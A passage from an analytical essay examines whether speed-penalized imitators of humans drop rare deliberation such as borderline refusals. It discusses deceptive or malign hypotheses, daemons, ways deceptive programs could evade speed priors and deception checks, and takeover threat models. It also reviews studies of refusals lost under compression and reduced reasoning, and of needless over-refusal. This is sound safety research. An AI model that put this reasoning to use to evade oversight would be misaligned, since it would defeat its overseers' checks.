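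In every row, skipping a borderline case does one hour of harm on average. That average comes from 3 hours of harm in one case out of three in the first row, and from 1,000 hours of harm in one case out of a thousand in the last. Someone who reviewed 300 of the imitator's decisions would almost certainly find some of the 3-hour errors but probably none of the 1,000-hour errors.

Many high-stakes decisions take little deliberation, though. A nurse who sees the wrong drug going into a drip stops it within a second, and a driver brakes for a child without thinking it over. These decisions may still take a lot of computation to predict, as the forged signature did. People settle many other dangerous requests immediately by following standing rules.

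People also spend a long time on trivial choices, such as the color of a wall or the wording on a farewell card. One reason is that a choice takes longest when the options seem about equally good. This matches the finding from the Rasch model that people answer dilemmas most slowly when they are evenly torn. If the options really are about equally good, picking the wrong one does little harm. This can be true even of a tragic choice. A hospital manager who has one liver and two equally sick boys may agonize for hours, but an imitator that picks the other boy also saves one life. The decision matters a great deal, but its stakes in the sense of premise (4) are low because a wrong prediction does little harm.

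So the premise holds for a narrower class than "careful moral judgments". It fits decisions, such as whether to sell someone a poison, in which two requests look alike, the right answers to them are far apart in value, and only a slow check tells the requests apart. None of the experiments on moral dilemmas measures whether such decisions make up a large share of what people deliberate about.

### Two models of limited attention

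Two well-known papers, one from economics and one from psychology, seem to conflict on how someone with limited attention should treat rare events. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's *Inattention to Rare Events* concludes that people prepare less for unlikely events. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu's *Overrepresentation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018) concludes that a sensible decision-maker should think about extreme outcomes more often than they happen.

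Maćkowiak and Wiederholt had disasters such as the global financial crisis in mind. The agents in their model plan ahead what to do in each contingency, and working out a good plan takes attention, which is limited. In a simple model of this kind, the expected loss from contingency i is

p × w × v × 2^(−2a)

where p is the contingency's probability, w is how costly mistakes are in it, v is how uncertain the agent is at first about the best action, and a is the attention it receives, in bits. Spreading a fixed amount of attention so as to minimize the total loss gives each contingency

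a = ½ log2(p × w × v) + a constant

or no attention at all if this number is negative. If w and v are the same everywhere, a contingency that is 10,000 times less likely than normal times gets 6.6 bits less attention. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt add that people are less prepared when the best action in the rare event has nothing to do with the best action in normal times. The office is similar, since renewing a million parking permits teaches a predictor nothing about chemists.

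Lieder and colleagues model someone who has to decide whether to accept a gamble and has time to imagine only a few outcomes. If she imagined outcomes as often as they occur, she would nearly always overlook the rare disaster. Her estimate of the gamble's value varies least if she imagines each outcome with a frequency proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where u(o) is the value of outcome o and ū is the average value, and then gives the outcomes she oversampled less weight. Suppose that a disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and lies 1,000 times as far from the average as anything else does. It should then make up about 9% of the outcomes she imagines. In ten tries, she would think of it with a probability of 61%, instead of 0.1% if she sampled by frequency alone.

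Both models multiply probability by stakes, but one result assumes equal stakes and the other assumes extreme ones. Most of the conflict disappears once the two models have the same stakes. If mistakes in the rare contingency are 1,000 times as harmful, the first formula gives it only 1.7 bits less attention than normal times, instead of 6.6. Lieder's agent still spends 91% of her samples on ordinary outcomes.

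The models do differ in what they use attention for. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's agents make a separate plan for each contingency, so effort spent on a plan is wasted unless that contingency occurs. Lieder's agent makes one choice that exposes her to every outcome at once, so each outcome she imagines helps her make that choice.

A runtime-penalized imitator is closer to the agents who plan ahead, except that w is fixed at 1 because log loss gives every decision the same weight. How close it is depends on the form of the penalty. The agents plan whether or not the contingency arrives, much as a network that runs all its layers on every input performs the long calculation for each parking permit. If the agents could wait to plan until the contingency arrived, they would do the work only as often as it was needed, and its probability would cancel, as it does under a fixed penalty on average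 time.

Lieder's model may describe the demonstrator instead. If she decides about the chemist by imagining what a poisoner could do, she gives that possibility far more thought than its frequency warrants because the stakes are high. Log loss doesn't depend on the stakes, so training on it doesn't push a predictor to do the same for that reason. However, if the thought of a poisoner makes her refuse at once, predicting the refusal takes little computation.

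### Modeling values and modeling quirks

Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes something very close to a runtime-penalized imitator. Developers would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them things, and record what they type. They would then pick the most probable policy given the record and freeze it. Cohen expected this policy to run quickly, "especially if we used some sort of speed prior". He hoped that many fast imitators could together keep anyone from building a dangerous AI.

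In the comments, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how developers would get such a predictor to spend its computation on people's values and strategic reasoning, rather than on their typical slips, biases that come from quirks of the human body, or images that happen to trigger a memory. Dai thought a system trained by reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards for reaching a goal, would avoid this waste because it would model people only in as much detail as the goal requires.

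Cohen replied that a predictor has to model people only in the situations they will be in. He also thought that quirks, which he considered safe to get wrong, would make up more of an imitator's remaining error than anything important to the task, since the task and the usual human way of doing it determine most of what people do. He thought that modeling people as planners who take time-saving shortcuts would naturally reproduce the biases everyone shares. He granted that some computation would be wasted but expected the effect to be small.

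This reply works well for competence, since an imitator that couldn't fill in a permit would often lose bits, but it is weaker for values, which often make a difference only when a request departs from the routine. If modeling one of the demonstrator's habits of phrasing saves a thousandth of a bit per request, it saves 1,000 bits over a million requests. That is about 21 times as much as the predictor could save by following all her reasoning in the 100 hard cases. Under a fixed penalty per second, this difference doesn't matter, because each calculation is kept or dropped according to what it saves by itself. But in a network of fixed size, modeling the habit and following the reasoning would require the same limited capacity, which would go to the habit.

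Dai also argued that an imitator needs an accurate model of human values to be safe, while a reinforcement learner can be dangerous with a very rough one. Cohen gave four reasons not to worry about moderate inaccuracy:

- An imitator that understood how its values differed from people's would have to contain an accurate model of people as well, so it would be more complex than an imitator that simply used that model.
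- Complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error, and smaller errors "don't seem world-ending".
- Operators could keep control through the incentives they offer.
- People pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, and their imitators would too.

These reasons are fairly convincing for revolts and takeovers, but they don't cover the shortcut's wrong approvals at the office. Operators can't correct those without redoing the demonstrator's reasoning.

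### Planning without the restrictions

David Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that an imitator that plans might go wrong on a larger scale. A flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions, under a prior that favors simple explanations, should come to approximate the process behind those decisions, which includes planning. The model probably won't reproduce that process exactly, so it might plan toward aims nobody intended and adopt dangerous intermediate goals on the way. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or has a limit on how much she values any outcome, and the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered and noted that mistakes in imitation might be relatively harmless.

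Cohen first thought the worry was about human-like planning toward slightly wrong goals, which he thought would not cause a catastrophe. Krueger answered that he meant superhuman planning, because planning without human limits is presumably simpler to describe. Cohen then pointed out that each such hypothesis predicts the person will try to take over the world or do something equally drastic. The person never does, so a Bayesian predictor drops these hypotheses almost immediately. A hypothesis that gives each of ten ordinary actions a probability of 1 in 1,000 loses about 100 bits, which divides its weight by roughly 2^100.

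Krueger called this "a very good argument" but said he was picturing something closer to a neural network. Such a network might learn to plan in one sudden step and learn the human limits and rules of thumb only later. In between, it would plan without them, which could be dangerous.

Cohen and Hutter later answered a version of the argument in which the optimal way to do something is often simpler than the human way. They reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that it would be strange if the best explanation were that the person acts like a human in most contexts and like a perfect optimizer in a few special ones. Even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, is easy to distinguish from the behavior of an optimizer that first takes over the world as a precaution.

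They also consider an intuition that they say should not be attributed to Krueger. Two explanations of the data may differ by only a small edit, so a messy learning system might settle on the wrong one. They answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, regardless of what similar explanations do. If a small edit leads to a better explanation, an advanced learner will likely make that edit.

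#### Small edits that take a lot of computation

This answer assumes that only the fit matters. A runtime penalty also counts running time, which a tiny edit to the program can increase enormously. Suppose a predictor models the demonstrator as considering 10 options at each step and looking 3 steps ahead, so it has to examine 1,000 sequences of actions. If she really looks 8 steps ahead, correcting the model changes a single digit but raises the number of sequences to 100 million.

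Under S_Kt, multiplying the total running time by 100,000 adds a one-time penalty of 16.6 bits. If the correction saves 0.469 bits per hard case, 36 hard cases are enough to outweigh that penalty, so Cohen and Hutter's answer still holds. Under a fixed penalty per second, however, the better-fitting explanation can still score worse, no matter how much data there is.

Their point about strange, patchwork explanations is also weaker here. An imitator with shortcuts is a patchwork because it models the demonstrator's reasoning in most situations and uses a crude rule in a few. But the crude rule may be both shorter and faster than the reasoning it replaces. If so, neither simplicity nor speed counts against the imitator.

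For Krueger's own example, however, a runtime penalty makes things safer. Limiting the number of planning steps saves computation, so the penalty encourages the imitator to learn the limit. It discourages only restrictions that add computation. Someone who arranges deliveries might plan only to the end of the month and also check whether her schedule leaves any driver dangerously tired. The one-month limit saves computation, while the check on the drivers adds some. A penalized imitator will therefore tend to be short-sighted and lack some of the demonstrator's scruples, but it is unlikely to become a far-sighted schemer. In Krueger's picture of learning, the dangerous period ends when the network learns the restrictions, but it never ends for a check that saves too little log loss to justify its computation, because the penalized network doesn't learn that check.

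#### Departures too rare to count

Cohen and Hutter claim more broadly that gross departures from human conduct make an extremely poor imitation. But log loss depends on how often a departure happens as well as how gross it is. Suppose an imitator gives some disastrous act a probability of 1 in a million at every decision, while the demonstrator would do it once in a billion decisions. The excess loss is about 0.0000014 bits per decision, or 1.4 bits over a million decisions. An imitator that samples its actions would do the disastrous thing about once in that time.

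Cohen, Hutter and Nanda remark in their paper on online imitation learning that outcomes a demonstrator keeps extremely unlikely may be arbitrarily bad. This makes sense if people put more effort into preventing worse outcomes. Suppose the demonstrator takes precautions until the remaining danger averages one hour of harm per decision. An outcome she keeps to a probability of one in a billion could then do a billion hours of harm. The imitator that gives this outcome a probability of one in a million raises the average harm from 1 hour to 1,000 hours per decision, for the same 1.4 bits in total.

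A quick check before each act might bring the probability back down. But if the check takes a tenth of a second and the runtime penalty is 0.0001 bits per second, it adds 0.00001 bits per decision, about seven times what it saves, so selection would remove it.

This is less alarming for two reasons. First, taking over the world would require a long series of actions that the demonstrator would never take. If each is an independent slip with a probability of one in a million, the chance of ten in a row is one in 10^60. Such slips are far too unlikely to form a plan, so Cohen and Hutter's conclusion about extinction largely stands. Second, many disastrous actions are easy to recognize, and an imitator that never did anything without a precedent in its records would avoid them with little computation. The remaining danger comes from single actions that look ordinary, such as selling a poison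 to the wrong buyer.

In a forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew objected that developers can make almost any AI safe by limiting its capabilities, but that relying on such limits is unsound in the long run. For imitators, limits can be a problem from the start. Cohen and Hutter's case rests on the claim that an advanced imitator will imitate people well. Limiting its computation makes the imitation worse and can therefore make the imitator less safe.

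### Needless refusals and people who ask again

An imitator that samples also refuses about 9 of the 90 hard requests that the demonstrator would grant. These refusals can do as much harm as wrong approvals, for instance if a patient doesn't get a medicine. Usually, though, the person refused knows about it and can ask again, while someone wrongly approved has no reason to complain.

This difference changes the final balance of errors when people can resubmit. Suppose everyone the imitator refuses sends the same request once more, and the imitator draws a fresh answer. On average, only about 1 of the 90 people who should succeed is still refused after the second try, but 9.9 of the 10 who should fail have now succeeded. A policy that refuses at random will eventually approve anyone who keeps asking, whereas a demonstrator who found the deciding line in the chemist's order will find it again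 and refuse again.

People who want the imitator to comply may also change how often hard cases come up. The calculations so far assumed that hard cases are as rare in use as they were in training. But if people learn that the office approves orders the demonstrator would have stopped, they will send more of them. If the requests she would refuse rise from 10 to 10,000 per million while the 90 legitimate ones stay the same, an imitator that samples at the old odds wrongly grants 9,000 requests, and one that always takes the most likely action wrongly grants all 10,000. The frozen policy in *Just Imitate Humans?* would go on doing this indefinitely. Its training data would also contain few refusals if, as Cohen suggested, the data came from happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions.

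Retraining on the demonstrator's new decisions would help, but it wouldn't restore her judgment. She now refuses 99.1% of the hard cases, so a calibrated shortcut gives refusal that probability, and an imitator that takes the likeliest action refuses everyone, including the 90 with a good reason to ask. The shortcut's excess loss is only about 0.074 bits per hard case, down from 0.469. Under a fixed penalty on average time, the highest penalty at which the predictor follows her reasoning therefore falls to about a sixth of what it was. Under a penalty on the longest case, the frequency of hard cases also matters. The added requests have made them about a hundred times as common, so the highest penalty rises about sixteenfold, despite the smaller loss per case.

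## What compressed and faster neural networks get wrong

If the argument is right, cutting a neural network's computation should barely change its average accuracy but increase its errors on rare inputs. The network should stop making refusals that need thought before it stops making those that follow from a standing rule.

A test of this prediction needs plainly harmful, borderline and harmless requests. It needs the harmless ones because a network that refuses fewer requests of every kind may only have become more lenient. A network that has lost the demonstrator's judgment refuses the wrong requests, as the sampling shortcut does at the office.

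The closest experiments either compress a network or change how long it reasons before it answers. Neither is the same as selecting for the lowest sum of log loss and a runtime penalty. Most of the language models in these experiments also learned partly by reinforcement, so they aren't pure imitators.

### What pruned image networks forget

Developers often compress networks by pruning, which sets some of the learned numbers (the weights) to zero, or by quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied both in networks that classify images. For each level of pruning they trained 30 networks and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. They counted an image as affected if the most common label among the compressed networks differed from the most common label among the uncompressed ones. The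 results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were:

| Network | Average accuracy | Share of images affected | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 3.6% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 4.4% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 6.1% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 10.3% | 637 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 4.0% | 58 |
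| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 4.2% | 119 |

Removing half the weights lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points, yet 170 classes gain or lose significantly relative to the average. The losses are much larger than the gains. This fits the prediction well. When 90% of the weights are removed, the pattern is less clear, since accuracy has dropped by 4 points and most classes have changed.

The share of affected images is weaker evidence than it looks. Rounding to 16 bits lowers accuracy by only 0.03 points but changes the usual label of 4% of the images, more than removing 30% of the weights does. Many of these images are probably near-ties, where almost any disturbance changes the top label. The uncompressed networks classify only about 40% of affected images correctly, compared with 77% of all images, so more than half of the changes probably replace a label that was already wrong.

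Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which ones compression had affected. The affected images more often required a fine distinction, such as that between a rock crab and a fiddler crab (43.55% against 8.9% of the others), showed several objects (59.15% against 39.53%), and had a wrong or inadequate label (20.05% against 8.90%). Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression harms the "long-tail of less frequent instances". But most of the attributes in the human study concern difficulty or faulty labels, and none measures how often similar images occur. The study therefore supports premise (2)'s claim about computation better than its claim about rarity.

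The effect of pruning also depends on how scarce weights are for the task. Pruning 90% of the weights affected 10.3% of ImageNet images but only 2.2% of images in CIFAR-10, which has just ten classes. The researchers suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for the easier task. By the same logic, an imitator with plenty of spare capacity could lose much of it before getting worse at reproducing any of the demonstrator's hard refusals.

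This compression experiment comes closest to premise (1), because the pruned networks kept training as they shrank, so training could in effect determine what they lost. However, the experiment limited the networks' size rather than their running time, and misclassifying a crab has no particular consequences.

### Refusals in compressed language models

A language model's key-value cache stores intermediate results for all the text the model has processed so far. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded these stored numbers in eleven models and checked which harmful requests each model stopped refusing. They compared the lost refusals with the change in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits per token (a word or part of one). Engineers who compress a model usually monitor its perplexity and accuracy but don't retest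 its refusals.

For Mistral-7B, rounding to 4 bits multiplied perplexity by only 1.03. Yet the model then complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused from AdvBench, a list of 520 openly harmful requests. On its face this is the predicted pattern, with a nearly unchanged average and a large loss of refusals. Other models behaved differently:

- Llama-3.1 became much worse at predicting text at 3 bits but lost only 1.7% of its refusals.
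- Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits.
- Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% at 4 bits, but its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so it had stopped working as a language model at all.

A factor of 1.03 amounts to a loss of about 0.043 bits per token, or 43 bits over a thousand tokens, which is almost as much as the office shortcut loses in a million requests. An engineer might overlook this difference, but it would matter in selection by total log loss.

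The lost refusals also don't support the argument, because AdvBench consists of plain requests that a standing rule could handle. Xu and colleagues also tested harder cases, in which a user builds up trust over several turns, changes the context or sets up a role-play. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B kept all its refusals in these conversations, and Qwen lost 75%. Both models lost a smaller share of refusals than on AdvBench, but if the argument were right, they should have lost a larger share. The comparison is rough because it covers only requests that each model refused before compression and because the two sets differ in more than difficulty.

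Xu and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to how a model stores the signal to refuse. A few directions in its internal activity carry this signal, apparently faintly, so rounding errors that hardly affect other features can drown it out. If so, the refusals disappeared because they were fragile, and nothing selected a shortcut in their place. Giving small groups of numbers their own rounding scale, or leaving the most sensitive layers unrounded, recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals and slowed the models by less than 1%, so those refusals never needed much computation.

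When rounded to 2 bits, some models did lose the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. They were tested on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Yi-1.5-9B went from refusing 2.0% of the safe prompts to refusing 85.2%, and it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had earlier refused. It was then more likely to refuse a safe prompt than one of those unsafe ones. This resembles the loss of judgment at the office, but such severe rounding probably damages much else in the model.

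#### When the average hides opposite changes

Milder rounding can change individual models a great deal while barely moving the average. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) also tested models on the 250 safe XSTest prompts. On average, the models refused 18.6% of these prompts at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. At 4 bits, however, needless refusals rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model of the same family. Two other models also changed significantly, one in each direction. No change at 8 bits was significant.

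These are borderline requests, so the instability is relevant, but the argument doesn't predict a rise in one model and a fall in a related one. The analysis of needless refusals also leaves out the unsafe prompts, so it can't show whether a model whose refusal rate on safe prompts fell by 15 points has become better at judging them or just refuses less overall.

#### Removing whole layers

Depth pruning removes entire layers from a network. Because a network processes its input layer by layer, this shortens the longest chain of steps, making depth pruning a closer match for a runtime penalty than rounding is. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) applied depth pruning to several families of small language models. The families refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and between 29% and 51% afterwards.

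The effect of retraining then depended on the training data. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of benign ones. After pruning and retraining on data that included safety examples, the smaller model again refused both kinds of prompt at about the original rates. When the retraining data left out the safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of benign ones.

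The gap between the two refusal rates hardly differs, at 46 points for the original and 44 for the model that saw no safety examples. That model had become far more willing to comply, but it distinguished unsafe prompts from benign ones about as well as before, so its 50% doesn't mean it lost half its ability to do so. The smaller model could recover the original's refusals, which also suggests that it had enough layers for them. The figures in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* don't separate plainly harmful prompts from borderline ones, so they don't show which refusals are hardest to keep in a shallow network.

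### Less time to think

Reasoning models write out intermediate text, called thinking, before they answer. Users can often turn this off, and a model can think longer about some requests than others, so limiting thinking resembles a penalty on average time.

The most direct test is in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. Anthropic ran four of its models in their default mode and with extended thinking. The standard test used about 6,000 handwritten prompts, and a harder one used 140,000 machine-written prompts. In the harder test, harmful requests were less explicit about their purpose, and harmless ones came with elaborate justifications or an academic setting.

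The table gives error rates in percent, first in the default mode and then with extended thinking. An error is a harmful response to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one.

| Model | Harmful, standard | Harmful, harder | Harmless, standard | Harmless, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 → 0.26 | 0.89 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.56 | 0.06 → 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 → 0.18 | 0.87 → 0.58 | 0.74 → 0.93 | 0.95 → 0.71 |
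| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.63 → 1.47 | 1.56 → 1.65 | 0.10 → 0.07 | 11.69 → 5.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.55 → 1.05 | 0.95 → 1.81 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 7.15 → 4.87 |

The prediction mostly fails for harmful requests. Without extended thinking, all four models made 1.5 to 2.4 times as many errors on the standard requests. On the harder, disguised requests, the two Opus models made 1.2 and 1.5 times as many, Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear difference, and Haiku 4.5 made about half as many. Thinking therefore helped more on the standard requests than on the disguised ones, and it made Haiku worse on the disguised ones.

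The results for harmless requests fit the prediction better. With extended thinking, Sonnet 4.5's needless refusals of harder requests fell from 11.69% to 5.32%, while its refusals of standard ones hardly changed. Its error rate on harder harmful requests stayed about the same, so the extra thinking seems to have improved its judgment rather than just making it more permissive. Haiku's needless refusals also fell, from 7.15% to 4.87%, but its harmful responses rose from 0.95% to 1.81%, which looks more like a general shift toward compliance. Opus 4.6 almost never refused harder harmless requests with or without extended thinking, so it had little room to improve.

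These comparisons have weaknesses. The standard prompts came in seven languages and the harder ones only in English, which may be why Sonnet and Haiku, in default mode, did better on the "harder" harmful requests. In English alone, with both modes combined, Sonnet's error rate was 1.40% on the standard set and 1.60% on the harder one, so the disguises added little difficulty. They also may not have required much more reasoning, since a thinly disguised request is closer to the forged signature in the office example than to the chemist's order.

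Anthropic has since stopped publishing the figures that this comparison needs. Its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 averages results with and without thinking. Anthropic says there that it retired the harder prompts because recent models scored at or near the maximum on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also combines the two modes for developer access, where the model gave harmless responses to 96.34% of harmful requests and refused 0.09% of benign ones. In Anthropic's consumer product, where the model always thinks, the figures were 98.54% and 0.47%, but the product also adds safety instructions, so the difference can't be attributed to thinking. Anthropic's reviewers found that failures clustered in requests framed as fiction or as a mockup, where the harmful purpose was less obvious. This is consistent with the remaining errors being in borderline cases, but it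 doesn't show that more computation would correct them.

#### Little effect, or the opposite effect

Other comparisons found that thinking changes refusals very little. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and the non-compliance rate changed by at most 1.5 points in any of them. In Qwen3-32B, however, turning reasoning on changed the explanations. The share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, while the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75.4% to 82.9%. As with the demonstrator's letters, reasoning seems to have affected the explanation more than the decision, although the other models didn't show the same pattern.

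More thinking can make a model worse at declining questions it shouldn't answer. *UtilityBench* (2026) mixes questions that a model can answer with others that it should decline, and penalizes some errors more than others. Turning thinking on made four models more accurate on the answerable questions, but it also made them answer more often, including when they should have declined. Overall usefulness didn't improve consistently, because the penalties for these wrong answers could outweigh the gain in accuracy. The test didn't cover harmful requests, so it bears on moral judgment only indirectly.

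#### Decisions made before the thinking starts

The strongest contrary evidence is that a reasoning model's refusal can often be predicted from the first token of its thinking. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four openly available reasoning models with 2,500 harmful prompts from difficult test sets and several thousand benign ones. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from each model's internal state at that first token, whether the model would refuse. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

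They also kept only the first fifth of each piece of thinking and generated eight answers from it. Disagreement among the answers scored below 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the maximum and coin tosses would average 0.875. A model's first few sentences of thinking therefore nearly determined the result. Most shifts between refusing and complying within the thinking had no significant effect on the final answer. Forcing the models to think past their usual stopping point didn't change this.

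Turning thinking on or off changed the majority answer for between 3% and 30% of prompts, but it didn't reduce both kinds of error in any of the four models. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning were more cautious and complied less, while GPT-OSS-20B complied more.

These results may mean that refusals take little computation even for a reasoning model, which would count against premise (3). But the quick decisions were often wrong. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, and GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the benign ones. A model that had already learned a shortcut would probably also make early, predictable and often mistaken decisions. The experiment can't show whether a careful person would have needed long deliberation over the same prompts. Ri and colleagues also don't trace the early decisions to a penalty on computing time or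 establish which stage of training produces them.

Training models to reason more carefully about safety mostly changed how often they refused. One method, ThinkSafe, cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful prompts from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its needless refusals from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another, STAR-1, cut GPT-OSS-20B's needless refusals from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. Neither method consistently made the models' changes of stance matter more to their answers. Giving a model time to deliberate, and even examples of deliberation, doesn't ensure that its decision will depend on its deliberation. An imitator without a runtime penalty could have the same fault if its training never made it rely on the reasoning it writes.

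## Ways to protect rare deliberation and what each costs

### Weakening the penalty

Developers could lower the runtime penalty until the predictor no longer scores better by skipping the demonstrator's reasoning. In the office example, a predictor keeps following her hour of thought at any fixed penalty below about 0.00013 bits per second. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen wrote that nobody needs to worry about a sequence predictor striking the wrong balance between accuracy and speed, because its developers can tune that balance. But lowering the penalty also removes some of the protection developers wanted from it.

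Some of the hope for that protection comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu that Hubinger quotes. In its main example, a model predicts what cameras will show, and its internal state may contain the information that somebody tampered with a camera, even though the picture looks fine. A second component, the reporter, should give people such information. A good reporter translates directly from the model's internal state, while a bad one simulates a person watching the pictures and gives that person's answer. Simulating a person's inferences takes a lot of computation, and the translator can reuse what the model has already computed, so a penalty on computation might favor the good reporter.

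In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger calls this argument fragile. It works only if the person's inferences are too hard for the bad reporter to get right every time in training. ARC's *ELK prize results*, a review of contest proposals on the problem, considers cases in which the simulated person is much simpler and faster than the translator, so a penalty would favor the wrong reporter.

In *Open question*, Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his word for a program with aims of its own. One of his examples is the smallest circuit that predicts his behavior at some level of accuracy. A daemon that predicts well only to serve its own aims has to work out that it should predict well. A smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and always try to predict well. Christiano saw two main difficulties in proving this. Nobody has defined a daemon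 precisely, and cryptography might scramble a daemon's workings so thoroughly that no efficient method could find the smaller circuit inside it.

The same cut can remove the demonstrator's deliberation. If her reasoning nearly always ends in "agree", a smaller circuit can output "agree" directly. Skipping her reasoning loses 47 bits per million requests in training, while skipping the daemon's loses nothing because its answer there is always yes. But Christiano's example requires only some level of accuracy, and if that level is 99.99%, the smallest circuit will skip both.

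#### How strong the penalty has to be

Vanessa Kosoy doubts that a moderate penalty would exclude malign hypotheses. Emulating a brain takes an enormous amount of computation, so a malign reasoner probably adds little to the total. Only an extreme penalty would rule it out, and she suspects that it would also make learning infeasible.

The malign hypothesis may also have the shorter program, because a full description of a person is very long and a reasoner that understands evolution and physics could deduce part of it. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* similarly argued that any hard limit on running time that allows the simulation of a human mind also allows a superhuman reasoner that works out what people are like.

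Suppose the malign hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the honest one, which gives it about a million times the weight in Solomonoff's mixture. Let the prior divide a program's weight by its total running time to the power g:

weight = 2^(−ℓ) / t^g

S_Kt has g = 1. If the malign hypothesis takes r times as long as the honest one, the penalty outweighs its shorter length when

g × log2 r > 20

The same power g applies to the demonstrator's deliberation, which multiplies total running time by 1.36 and so adds 0.44 × g bits to the penalty. Each hard case offsets 0.469 bits of this. The table leaves out any extra program length that deliberation needs.

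| Extra time the malign hypothesis takes | g needed to exclude it | Penalty on deliberation | Hard cases needed to offset it | Requests until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 8.9 bits | 19 | 190,000 |
| 10% | 145 | 65 bits | 138 | 1.4 million |
| 1% | 1,390 | 618 bits | 1,320 | 13 million |
| 0.1% | 13,900 | 6,150 bits | 13,100 | 131 million |

Kosoy's objection concerns the lower rows. If the malign program is 1,000 bits shorter instead of 20, every figure after the first column is 50 times larger.

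A malign hypothesis that simulates a whole universe is much easier to exclude. If it takes 2^100 times as long as the honest predictor, g = 0.2 is enough to exclude it and adds a penalty of only 0.09 bits to deliberation. Developers can therefore keep a weak penalty against very slow malign hypotheses without endangering the demonstrator's refusals.

Even the extreme penalties in the table only delay deliberation, because they grow with the logarithm of total time. If a deliberating program is 1,000 bits longer than the shortcut, it needs 2,134 hard cases to overtake the shortcut under S_Kt and about 3,450 at g = 1,390. For an office that handles a million requests a year, the wait increases from 21 years to 34.

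Penalizing each second of runtime at a fixed rate can separate the two programs with a much lower penalty. The malign hypothesis benefits from its shorter program only once, but it incurs the penalty for its extra computing time repeatedly. If it takes 1% longer than the honest predictor, it uses about 13,600 extra seconds per million requests. At 0.0001 bits per second, a rate low enough for deliberation to survive, that adds 1.36 bits per million requests, so its 20-bit advantage is gone after about 15 million requests.

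This works only if the malign program keeps repeating its extra reasoning. Hubinger points out that a deceptive program with memory could work out once what its developers want and look it up afterwards. An hour of such reasoning would add 0.36 bits in total, no matter how long the history is.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* gives a more hopeful assessment of programs that can't carry memories from one task to the next. A deceptive program with a very simple aim then has to work out what its trainers want on every task. An honest program stores this information, which makes it longer but faster. The post argues that if the time penalty is strong enough, storing a fact usually adds less to the combined penalty than rederiving it. A deceptive program could instead store what the trainers want and only check whether training is over, but according to the post, it would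 probably still be slightly longer and slower than the honest program.

Developers could make deception slower instead of raising g. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* suggests that checks for deception during training would force a deceptive program to use extra computation to evade them. If such checks raised its extra running time from 1% to 100%, the necessary g would fall from 1,390 to 20.

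Cohen was fairly optimistic that penalties on time or memory would weed out malign programs. Dai wondered whether Cohen's reasoning would still hold with better training methods, since it relied partly on current methods finding only solutions that no small change improves. Anyone persuaded by Cohen and Hutter that advanced imitators probably won't cause extinction has less need for the penalty and little reason to accept an extreme one.

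### Asking the person

An imitator can hand the decisions it is unsure about back to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues designed one that starts with a list of models of her, each with a prior weight. For every decision, it goes through these steps:

1. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what the demonstrator did. Only decisions that she made herself count.
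2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The developers choose α, which is a small number.
3. For each possible act, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
4. It picks an act at random using those lowest probabilities. If they add up to less than 1, it asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

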